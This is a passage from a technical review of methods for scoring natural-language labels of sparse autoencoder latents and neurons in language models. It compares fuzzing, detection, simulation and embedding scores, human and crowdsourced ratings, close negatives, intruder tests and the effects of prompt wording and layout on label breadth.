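Labels for latents score lower on clarity, on average, than on the other two measures that concern activating text. Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's labels for 1,000 randomly chosen latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents, average clarity was 0.43, compared with 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. For one with about 65,000 latents, clarity dropped to 0.29, while the other two dropped by only 0.03 and 0.04. This pattern would be expected if labels become too general as latents become more specific, and Puri and colleagues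 suggest a similar explanation.

With the researchers' own labelling method, labels for the same model's neurons had higher clarity than labels for its latents (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). It seems easier to write a text that activates a neuron than one that activates a latent, but the neuron's label leaves out more of what the neuron responds to.

### How far the scores agree, and what they cost

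Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings and with one another. People rated how well 81 labels matched a total of 700 passages, and the researchers averaged each label's ratings over at least five passages. To compare the scores with one another, they used 800 labels for latents on four layers of Gemma 2 9B. All correlations below are Spearman correlations, which depend only on how each score ranks the labels. The costs are for scoring 100 passages per label with Llama 3.1 70B at the prices of the time, except for embedding, which used its own small model.

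| Score | Correlation with human ratings | With simulation | With detection | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | 0.44 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | – | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.62 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.71 | about $50 |

Simulation can be run in two ways. The cheaper way makes the predictions for all tokens in a single pass, but it needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't offer. The other makes them one token at a time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, this would have cost $219,100, compared with $6,200 for fuzzing and $5,500 for detection.

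The scores fall roughly into two groups. Fuzzing and simulation depend on identifying the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend on identifying the right passages. Fuzzing and simulation correlate strongly, but surprisal and embedding have the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.79. Fuzzing also correlates well with detection, which makes it the closest to an all-round score in this comparison.

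Fuzzing's lead on human ratings is less decisive because the highest rating on the four-point scale was for a label that "describes the activation of the tokens", which favours scores that work token by token. Some of the disagreement between the scores also comes from using weak models as scorers. On a smaller set of 100 latents, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation raised the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38.

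A more serious doubt is whether any single score is stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scoring on about 250 latents from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. The closer this share is to 1, the more consistently latents keep their scores when the procedure changes.

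When the researchers changed only the random set of activating examples, the value was below 0.36 for every score and slightly negative for simulation and purity. Most of the ten best latents with one set were not among the ten best with another. Averages over many latents changed much less, so these scores are more reliable for describing a whole set of labels than for choosing between two labels.

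Fuzzing did badly in another of van der Ben and colleagues' tests, which checked whether a label keeps its score when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Scores from simulation and detection changed little, with values between 0.82 and 0.93, but the values for fuzzing were 0.24 and 0.27. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. This is hard to reconcile with fuzzing's strong results when compared with human ratings. The two studies used different subject models and scorers, so neither result necessarily applies to the other's set-up. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only 320,000 tokens of text per corpus, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so rare latents may have had few examples.

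### What disagreement reveals

When two scores disagree about a label, the difference can show what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that the explainer labeled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", adding that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

In fuzzing, the scorer was shown passages such as "this is technically correct syntax" with the word "is" marked, and it correctly identified a linking verb. In detection, no words were marked. The scorer rejected passages like this one and accepted others on which the latent was inactive, including a sentence in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". Verbs of this kind occur in almost any passage, so the label is little help in predicting which passages activate the latent. It describes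 the tokens well but the context too vaguely, and the fuzzing score alone would not have revealed this.

Fuzzing can also give high scores to labels that are vague about which tokens activate the latent. One label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text. In simulation, it had to predict which part of the address activates the latent, which the label didn't specify.

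Simulation and embedding scores can disagree even when a label is accurate. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus", but 0.43 on embedding. Sentences such as "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day" contain the word but are not close in meaning to a description of conjunctions. Embedding therefore tends to underrate accurate labels that concern grammar rather than subject matter. A label about words for direction and movement scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words, such as "waited" instead of "to close down".

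Puri and colleagues found a similar conflict among labels for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. The explainer had been trained on labels with good simulation scores, and Puri and colleagues think this training favored simulation scores over the other qualities. If so, choosing training labels by one score can make the explainer's own labels worse by another.

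*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses these disagreements to decide which labels people should inspect. The system obtains labels from three explainers for each latent and gives each label three scores, assuming that a label is more reliable when explainers and scores agree. A researcher then sorts a small number of latents into categories, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest, 16,384 latents in their case study. One category is for labels that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone, and another is for labels that miss a surface pattern, such as part of a word. Latents with no coherent pattern go in a separate category, since a better label wouldn't help them. Explainers may agree because they share biases, so Kim and colleagues use the scores as a second check. They keep a person in the process because language models would otherwise both write and grade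 the labels, with no known correct answers for comparison.

### Human raters

People can also misjudge labels, depending on which inputs they see. In the most common kind of study, raters see the inputs with the highest activations and decide whether the label describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall. For example, if a latent activates only on phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop", raters who see only those passages could approve the label "the word *stop*" every time, because they would not see that the latent is inactive on other uses of the word. The ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected probably have the same weakness, since the scale seems to assume that each passage activates the latent. If so, fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 is not evidence that it detects labels that are too general.

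Experts can agree closely about a label while judging something other than its accuracy. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers separately rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 latents were. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865, and each researcher agreed with the automatic score on whether a description passed in at least 37 of the 40 cases. They agreed only 70% of the time when naming the relation between what activates a latent and what it does to the output. A description that is too broad may still be plausible, so agreement on plausibility is weak evidence that a description has the right breadth.

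A stricter test is to have people make the same predictions as the scorer. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, used three annotators with high-school-level English, who each made 450 predictions about 30 latents. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. High agreement can coexist with a lower correlation because, with 15 predictions per latent, one different answer changes a label's accuracy by almost seven percentage points, which can reorder labels with similar scores.

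In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for units in a medical search model and predicted, on a four-point scale, whether each unit would be active on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three mistakes, the experts predicted that the unit would be inactive but it was active, which suggests the labels were slightly too specific. The researchers chose the units from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so typical labels would probably do worse.

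Full simulation is slow for people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants labeled two units in an image model and then predicted activations for 16 patches in each of ten images. This took them 25 minutes on average, even with only three activation levels to choose from. The researchers removed participants whose labels for both units were missing or very unspecific. This makes the remaining answers a more useful comparison for the automatic method, but it hides how often people write labels that are too general.

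Crowdsourcing can collect many more judgements. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a label for a neuron in an image model, along with 15 images, and asked them to select the images that fit the label. The workers did not see the neuron's activations, which the researchers later compared with the workers' selections. They used a correlation meant to reflect all the images rather than only those that activated the neuron most, so a label could score lower for being too general as well as for being too specific.

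Most concepts are rare, and workers make mistakes, about 13% of the time in this study. If 50 images in a set of 50,000 showed lizards, workers with that error rate would correctly select about 44 of them but also select about 6,500 images without a lizard, so a good label would appear to have almost no precision. Having three workers rate every image would reduce the problem but cost about $600 per label.

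To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers mainly the images likely to affect the correlation, and corrected for this choice in the calculation. They also combined the workers' answers with an estimate from an image-recognition model, so that a single surprising answer had less effect. In a test on five neurons with clear concepts, two workers and 90 images per label were enough, with both changes, to estimate the correlation to within about 12% on average.

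They used this method on 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels. The best of the five labelling methods had an average correlation of only 0.19 and did not use a large language model. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language models focused on the highest activations and wrote labels too specific to cover the lower ones. They also warn that workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple labels over more accurate technical ones, in which case the method would need expert raters. Even without experts, it costs $0.72 per label, more than a hundred times as much as detection with Llama. Checking every label for an SAE with 131,000 latents would cost about $94,000.

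## Why a good score can hide a label of the wrong breadth

A label that is too general can get a higher detection score than one that fits well, even with an ideal scorer, which applies every label without mistakes. The three labels for the invented "stop" latent are an example of this.

Suppose a test on the "stop" corpus uses equal numbers of activating passages and random inactive ones, as Paulo and colleagues did. The label "the word *stop*" covers 950 of the 1,000 activating passages, so the scorer accepts 95% of the positives. The label also covers 19,050 inactive passages, but these make up only 1.91% of the inactive text, so the scorer correctly rejects the other 98.09% of the negatives. For the three labels, balanced accuracy is:

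"the word *stop*": ½ × (95% + 98.09%) = 96.5%

"*stop* after *don't* or *won't*": ½ × (90% + 99.98%) = 95.0%

"*stop* after *won't*": ½ × (29% + 99.999%) = 64.5%

The label that is too specific scores poorly, as it should. But the label that is too general scores higher than the good one, even though the latent is inactive on about 95% of the passages that label covers.

Random negatives barely test precision when a unit is rare. Let π be the share of passages that activate the unit, *P* the label's precision and *R* its recall. The share of inactive passages that the label wrongly covers is

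*f* = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × π/(1 − π)

and balanced accuracy is ½ × (*R* + 1 − *f*). If π is small, *f* is small too, unless precision is extremely low. A perfect label that someone narrows until its recall is 50% loses 25 percentage points, however rare the unit is. If they widen it until its precision is 50%, it loses 5.6 points for a unit that is active on 10% of passages, but only 0.05 points for one that is active on 0.1%.

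Real tests are also small. Among 100 random negatives, about two would contain "stop" on average. In about one test out of seven, none would, and the label "the word *stop*" would appear to cause no false alarms.

### Close negatives

The ranking changes if half the negatives are close negatives, in this case inactive passages that contain "stop". The label "the word *stop*" covers all 19,050 of these, so the scorer rejects none of them. It still rejects 98.09% of the random negatives, so it rejects 49.05% of all negatives, and balanced accuracy drops to ½ × (95% + 49.05%) = 72.0%.

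The good label causes 200 false alarms. Even if all 200 passages contain "stop", the scorer rejects 98.95% of the close negatives and 99.98% of the random ones, or 99.47% overall. Balanced accuracy is ½ × (90% + 99.47%) = 94.7%, almost the same as before. The label that is too specific stays at 64.5%.

Changing the scoring formula instead of the negatives would not have helped. The table shows what an ideal scorer would achieve with each label if activations and predictions were either 0 or 1. A balanced sample has equal numbers of activating and random inactive passages.

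| Score | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | "*stop* after *won't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, whole corpus | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| F1, balanced sample | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Correlation, whole corpus | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Correlation, balanced sample | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

On the whole corpus, the good label scores far higher than the others on both F1 and correlation, but the label that is too general scores highest on both when the sample is balanced.

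Scoring on ordinary text in its natural proportions would avoid this, but someone would have to read about 5,000 random inactive passages, on average, to find one false alarm from the good label. As with the crowdsourced ratings, scoring mistakes would also badly distort the result. If a scorer wrongly accepted 1% of the inactive passages, the good label's precision would appear to be 8% instead of 81.8%. Close negatives are more practical because they concentrate the test on passages where labels of different breadth lead to different predictions.

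Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of random negatives. Most of the latents they studied are active on less than 0.1% of the dataset, so the token that activates a latent is unlikely to appear in a random negative. The test therefore can't show whether the latent is active on that token in general or only in a particular context. They suggest taking negatives from latents with similar decoder directions. For the Gemma Scope latent that is active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l", a natural choice would be passages that activate the latent for a capital "L". The label "words beginning with L" would then produce many false positives.

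Paulo and colleagues did not test this proposal, and it can expose only distinctions that the SAE has learned. Close negatives may also test one label better than another. For example, passages containing "stop" would not reveal that the label "telling someone to stop" wrongly covers "quit that".

The score also depends on the proportion of close negatives. The label "the word *stop*" would score 96.5% with only random negatives, but 47.5%, which is worse than guessing, with only close ones. Scores from tests with different negatives are therefore not comparable, and none of them measures how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text.

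### Narrowing and widening correct labels

Simulation has a similar problem on the samples researchers usually use. Puri and colleagues write that it tends to favour broad, high-level labels, but they are commenting on earlier work, and their own results don't clearly support the claim. Labels that are too general would normally score lower on clarity, but the labels with the highest simulation scores scored slightly higher on clarity than the rest.

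*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* provides more direct evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues spoiled correct labels and checked whether the scores dropped. They represented each label as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each input, recording whether the input fits the label. To make a label too specific, they changed a random half of the yes answers to no. To make it too general, they changed random no answers to yes until the number of yes answers had doubled.

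They ran both tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on ideal neurons whose activity matched the label perfectly. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Score | Too specific, real neurons | Too specific, ideal neurons | Too general, real neurons | Too general, ideal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
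| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUROC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues required a drop for more than 90% of neurons in every column. Only five of the 18 scores they tested met this standard, including F1 and correlation on all inputs. The table omits the other three: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which always ranks labels in the same order as F1.

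Correlation fails as a test of a neuron's label when half the test inputs are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's labels, including labels with very high simulation scores.

Rarity explains most of the other failures. For ideal neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall dropped when the label became too general. For rarer neurons, the drop in the failing scores shrank towards zero. The formula for *f* implies that doubling the coverage of a perfect label lowers balanced accuracy by ½ × π/(1 − π), which is more than 0.001 only if the unit is active on more than about one input in 500. The same is true of AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy when the answers are yes or no.

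A real label that is too general usually covers extra inputs that are related to the correct ones. For example, the label "animals" for a neuron that is active only on dogs also covers other animals. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with broader categories instead of random additions and got essentially the same results.

Scores based on newly written texts tend to have the opposite bias, towards labels that are too specific. These scores usually treat all passages drawn from existing text as not fitting the label. Some of those passages do fit, so a score that was sensitive to such errors would penalise a good label. Researchers therefore use scores that tolerate these errors, but such scores also tolerate a label that covers only part of what activates the unit.

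The Clarity score from *FADE* can miss a label that is too narrow. It rescales a score that dropped for only 53% of real neurons when the label became too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining texts written for the test, which test precision, with natural text, which tests recall.

They also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and measured how well the scores separated correct pairings from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all inputs did best, at 0.88, while correlation on the strongest and random inputs reached only 0.66.

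Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81, even though it had often failed to drop when a label became too general. This is probably because most of the wrong labels in this test named something unrelated to the neuron's category, and random negatives are enough to expose them. Balanced accuracy may therefore be adequate for rejecting labels that are completely wrong, but not for choosing between "the word *stop*" and a more precise label.

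### The label, the scorer or the unit

A low score does not show whether the label is poor, the scorer misapplied it, or the unit has no pattern that a short label could describe.

Scorers are least reliable on borderline passages. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how well passages fit a label and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not fitting and 79% of those it rated as clearly fitting, but only 45% of those it rated as partly fitting. A version of Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4o on 32% of the partial fits.

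These borderline cases often distinguish a label of the right breadth from one that is slightly too broad. Leaving partial fits out of responsiveness and purity makes the ratings more reliable, but it may also remove some of the passages that would show where a label should stop.

A weak scorer can make a good label look bad. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the comparison, agreed with GPT-4o on only 21% of the clear fits. The choice of scorer also matters more for some scoring methods than for others. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same labels similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average.

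Some units respond to such a mix of unrelated words that no label, narrow or broad, would score well. One Gemma Scope latent in Puri and colleagues' study responds strongly to the word "each", but also to many unrelated common words. A label about "each" leaves out those words, and a label broad enough to include them would also cover a lot of text on which the latent is inactive.

Some layers seem to contain more of these units than others. With the same labelling method, neurons in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.44 for clarity and 0.43 for purity, compared with 0.67 and 0.61 in layer 20. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 units by hand and found that those in layer 12 were highly polysemantic. But they had tuned their labelling method on layer 20, so worse labels may explain part of the gap.

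### Scoring units without labels

One way to judge a unit separately from its label is to test it without the label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a person or a language model five passages of 32 tokens each. Four of them activate the latent. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and the task is to find it. They mark the active tokens in the first four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

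The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and found the intruder 64% of the time. They were more than 80% accurate on a third of the latents and less than 30% accurate on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each latent had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with theirs. People tended to do better than Claude, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns people can't see.

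This helps explain a low label score. If readers can easily find the intruder, the unit has a recognisable pattern, so the problem is probably the label or the scorer. If they can't, there may be no better label, or the pattern may depend on more than 32 tokens of text.

Label scores partly measure how clear the unit's pattern is. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), in an earlier version that used 56 latents, compared a language model's accuracy at finding the intruder with the scores of the latents' labels. The Pearson correlation was 0.74 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection. Squaring 0.74 suggests that the intruder test, which uses no label, can account for about 55% of the variation in fuzzing scores. A high fuzzing score may therefore depend as much on the unit as on the wording of its label.

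But the intruder test has the same weakness as random negatives. For the "stop" latent, all four activating passages would contain "stop" and the intruder almost certainly would not. A reader could find the intruder every time without noticing "don't" or "won't". Drawing the intruder from a similar latent would make the test stricter.

Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. In this version, all five passages activate the latent, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. If strength made no difference to the meaning, a model should find the intruder about 20% of the time, by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the four other passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest. A label that suits the strongest activations may therefore have the wrong breadth for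 weaker ones. In the reverse test, where the four other passages had weak activations, Llama did no better than chance.

The intruder test needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also propose a method that uses embeddings and takes less compute. It measures a new activating passage's average similarity to other activating passages and subtracts its average similarity to inactive ones. For an inactive passage, it reverses the subtraction. If the differences are large, the activating passages form a recognisable group.

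Scores computed with an ordinary embedding model had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's accuracy at finding intruders. The researchers suspected that such models don't process the marks around active tokens correctly, and later trained one specifically for the task.

The intruder test needs no description in words, so it can also be used on models that don't work with language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Accuracy was significantly above chance at the 5% level for 61 of them. The paper counts a latent as interpretable only if it meets a stricter standard of 50% accuracy.

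### Scores for untrained models

Even labels with good scores may describe units that reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

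For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each token in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test does not give every SAE a high score.

The likely explanation is that a random network still responds consistently to the same token, so an SAE can find latents for individual tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents in the randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents represented more abstract ideas. A latent that is active on a single token is easy to label at the right breadth, because the label only has to name the token. An SAE can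 therefore get a high average score because its latents are simple.

The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smaller Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference in single-layer models. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but stress that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from them.

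Randomising the SAE has a much larger effect on scores than randomising the subject model. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for latents from a trained SAE and 0.55 for those from an untrained one. Labels unrelated to their latents scored 0.51. We can therefore use fuzzing to check whether an SAE has found describable patterns, but not whether the subject model had to learn them.

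Average scores are at least repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's test of automated labels five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Luo and colleagues' hierarchical SAE scored only 0.008 higher than an ordinary one, which could be due to chance if their test is similarly noisy.

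Chanin also trained four variants of one type of SAE, three times each, and the label scores could not reliably distinguish the variants. Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin checked several other SAE benchmarks against artificial data in which the correct concepts are known. Chanin could not check label scores this way because the artificial data contain no text for a label to describe.

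## How the wording and layout of the prompt change the label

An explainer's prompt states the task and shows which tokens were active, often alongside worked examples with finished labels. It may also limit the label's length, set out reasoning steps, ask for a certain level of detail, or let the explainer answer that there is no pattern. Any of these could make labels broader or narrower. Researchers have measured how several of them affect scores, but their effect on breadth is still mostly conjecture.

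### The task statement

Prompts differ in what they direct the explainer to describe. Puri and colleagues ask for the common features of the highlighted tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". This suits a latent that is active on "all" wherever it occurs. For the "stop" latent, it would favour the overly general label "the word *stop*". Paulo and colleagues ask for a description that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns" in the text. This lets the explainer include more context, but it may also encourage labels stretched to fit every example. *ADAG* (2026), which describes the units in attribution graphs, asks what causes a neuron to "strongly activate". An explainer that took "strongly" literally would ignore weaker activations and might write a narrower label.

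Puri and colleagues' prompt and the one in *ADAG* also tell the explainer that a token's activation can depend only on earlier text. This is true of the subject models, so the reminder should prevent labels with an impossible condition, such as "*don't* when the next word is *stop*". But it could discourage labels like "say 8", which Lin's method found by listing the tokens that come next.

### Short labels and specific labels

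Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to keep its labels "short and concise". The *ADAG* prompt for describing what a neuron contributes to the output has a similar instruction, to make explanations "as concise as possible, using as few words as possible". A short label has little room for conditions, so these instructions should favour "the word *stop*" over "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*". But the shorter label is sometimes the more specific one, as with "Socrates" and "names of philosophers".

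They also don't always make labels short. Paulo and colleagues publish one label that is 29 words long. It begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", ends with a mention of "varied applications and contexts", and rules out very little text despite its length.

Their prompt also forbids lists of possible interpretations, which keeps the explainer from hedging. But if a latent is active only on Socrates and Los Angeles, an explainer that followed the rule strictly would have to leave one out or use the broader label "proper names".

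Other researchers instead ask for specific labels. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a search model's embeddings of whole sentences. They gave GPT-4o mini the sentences that activated each latent most strongly and asked for a three- or four-word label naming the "most specific" common thread possible. Their prompt gives "Opposition to Tax Reform" as an example, and the resulting labels include "Reference to Number 21".

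This instruction can make the label too specific. The strongest examples may share details that the latent doesn't depend on, and an explainer looking for the most specific pattern is likely to include them. For example, if the latent for the number 21 were also weakly active on 22 and 23, the top sentences might not show it, and the label would be too specific even though the explainer had followed the instruction perfectly.

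Little evidence supports either instruction. Paulo and colleagues tested activation values and reasoning steps in their prompts, but not the request for short labels. They prefer short labels because they believe these are more useful, and they point out that current scores don't account for length. Shin and Kim don't report labels from a different prompt or scores for their own labels. They present the detail in their labels as a strength, but without a test on new sentences, it could equally mean that the labels are too narrow.

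### Permission to find no pattern

An explainer that has to label examples with nothing in common may give a vague label, because that is the easiest kind to defend. The 29-word description of nouns is one such label, and it had a detection score of 0.68 and a fuzzing score of 0.56. The explainer may also fail to give a label, as in the Neuronpedia entry that contains paragraphs of its working.

Some prompts therefore let the explainer decline to give a label. Puri and colleagues tell it to return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the examples have no coherent theme. Shin and Kim tell it to answer "Unlabelable" and not to force a label on a weak pattern. They say most of the latents they tried received coherent labels, but don't say how many GPT-4o mini declined to label.

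Allowing the explainer to decline should reduce the number of vague labels, but it could also leave some units unlabeled when a good label exists. One of Shin and Kim's latents is active on sentences about the football club Ajax, the ship HMS Ajax and the Greek hero Ajax. An explainer that looked for a shared topic would decline to label the latent, even though the label "the name *Ajax*" covers all three.

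*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Each latent of its SAE picks out a group of up to 50 words in context, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks for coherence twice. In the first round, Claude labels the group if it judges it coherent. In the second, it is given the label with examples and can keep the label, replace it or reject the group. The second round could catch a label that leaves out some of the examples, but it is less likely to catch one that is too general, since every example would still fit.

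Tjuatja and Neubig then corrected some labels by hand and discarded others, including those that described fewer than ten of the examples. Their final labels therefore don't show how much the permission to reject a group contributed.

Letting the model decline to label a unit also makes prompts harder to compare. If researchers score only the units that received a label, the average score will probably rise because the hardest units have dropped out. A fair comparison would report how many units the model declined to label, or score both prompts only on the units it labelled under both.

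### Five ways to show the same activations

The best-known experiment on prompts, from 2023, tested different layouts. OpenAI's original prompt for labeling GPT-2 XL neurons listed each token with its activation, one pair per line. Lee and colleagues objected that this used about four times as many tokens as the text itself and made the text hard to follow. They designed four alternative layouts and used the same worked examples in each.

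The table shows how each layout would present an invented excerpt in which a neuron is active on the first "stop" but not the second. For simplicity, it treats each word as one token. The last column gives the average length of the real prompts, including the worked examples.

| Layout | What the explainer sees | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Don't 0, stop 9, at 0, the 0, next 0, stop 0 | 2,338 |
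| Summary | Don't stop at the next stop. Active: stop | 959 |
| Highlight | Don't [stop] at the next stop | 886 |
| Highlight and summary | Don't [stop] at the next stop. Active: stop | 1,032 |
| Highlight and summary with values | Don't [stop] at the next stop. Active: stop (9) | 1,360 |

The four new layouts mark or list only the highly activating tokens, defined as those at or above the 90th percentile.

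Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers and a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer. For the simulation scores, they used 20 random neurons from each of the 48 layers with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and 10 per layer with GPT-4, plus equal numbers of "interpretable" neurons, whose labels from OpenAI had scored above 0.35. For the human ratings, five of the researchers each judged one interpretable neuron per layer, for a total of 240 judgements per explainer. They compared each neuron's five labels with its recorded activations and rated each label from 1 to 5, without knowing which layout had produced it.

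| Layout | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Simulation score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.172 | 3.49 | 0.175 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.212 | 4.31 | 0.174 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.189 | 4.05 | 0.174 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.207 | 4.20 | 0.168 | 4.35 |
| Highlight and summary with values | 0.197 | 3.84 | 0.172 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, all four new layouts had significantly higher simulation scores than the original, and Summary scored highest. Raters also chose the Summary label as the best of the five for 32.5% of neurons, compared with 14.2% for the original. With GPT-4, the differences were not significant overall. The original layout scored slightly higher on the interpretable neurons, but those neurons were selected using scores that GPT-4 had produced with that same layout. The original had no such advantage on the random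 neurons.

Two further tests used embeddings to compare labels. Across 3,880 neurons, the similarity between GPT-3.5's labels and the ones OpenAI had published rose from 0.847 with the original layout to 0.880 with Summary. But some of OpenAI's labels are faulty, and a label that corrected a fault would score lower on this test. The other test used 19 artificial activation patterns for which the right label was known. Summary scored higher than the original by 0.008 with GPT-3.5 and 0.010 with GPT-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as on the edge of statistical significance.

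The simplest explanation is that the original layout was hard for GPT-3.5 to parse but not for GPT-4. Today's explainers are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so Summary's more lasting benefit is probably that it needs only 41% as many tokens.

None of these tests shows whether the labels became broader or narrower. Summary could plausibly make them too general. In the invented excerpt, every other layout shows that the second "stop" was inactive, which is a clue that the latent depends on context. Summary only lists the word "stop", so the explainer doesn't get that clue. Such clues may be rare in real excerpts, and a simulation test on strong and random excerpts would tend not to detect the resulting error.

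### Activation values and reasoning steps

Delphi's layout resembles the last one in Lee and colleagues' table. It marks the active tokens in the text and lists them afterwards with their values. Paulo and colleagues tested whether the values matter by removing them. They also tried a prompt that has the explainer list a few of the marked words, then describe features that the passages share, and then form a hypothesis.

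They used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and tested on more than 500 latents. The table gives the medians.

| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation values | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Without activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| With reasoning steps | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

These differences are much smaller than the differences between latents. With activation values in the prompt, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues write in an appendix that the reasoning steps slightly increased the scores, but no median rose, and the embedding score fell by 0.03. They left the steps out of their main experiments because the steps slowed labelling considerably. Newer explainers are often trained to reason before they answer, so this result for Llama may not apply to them.

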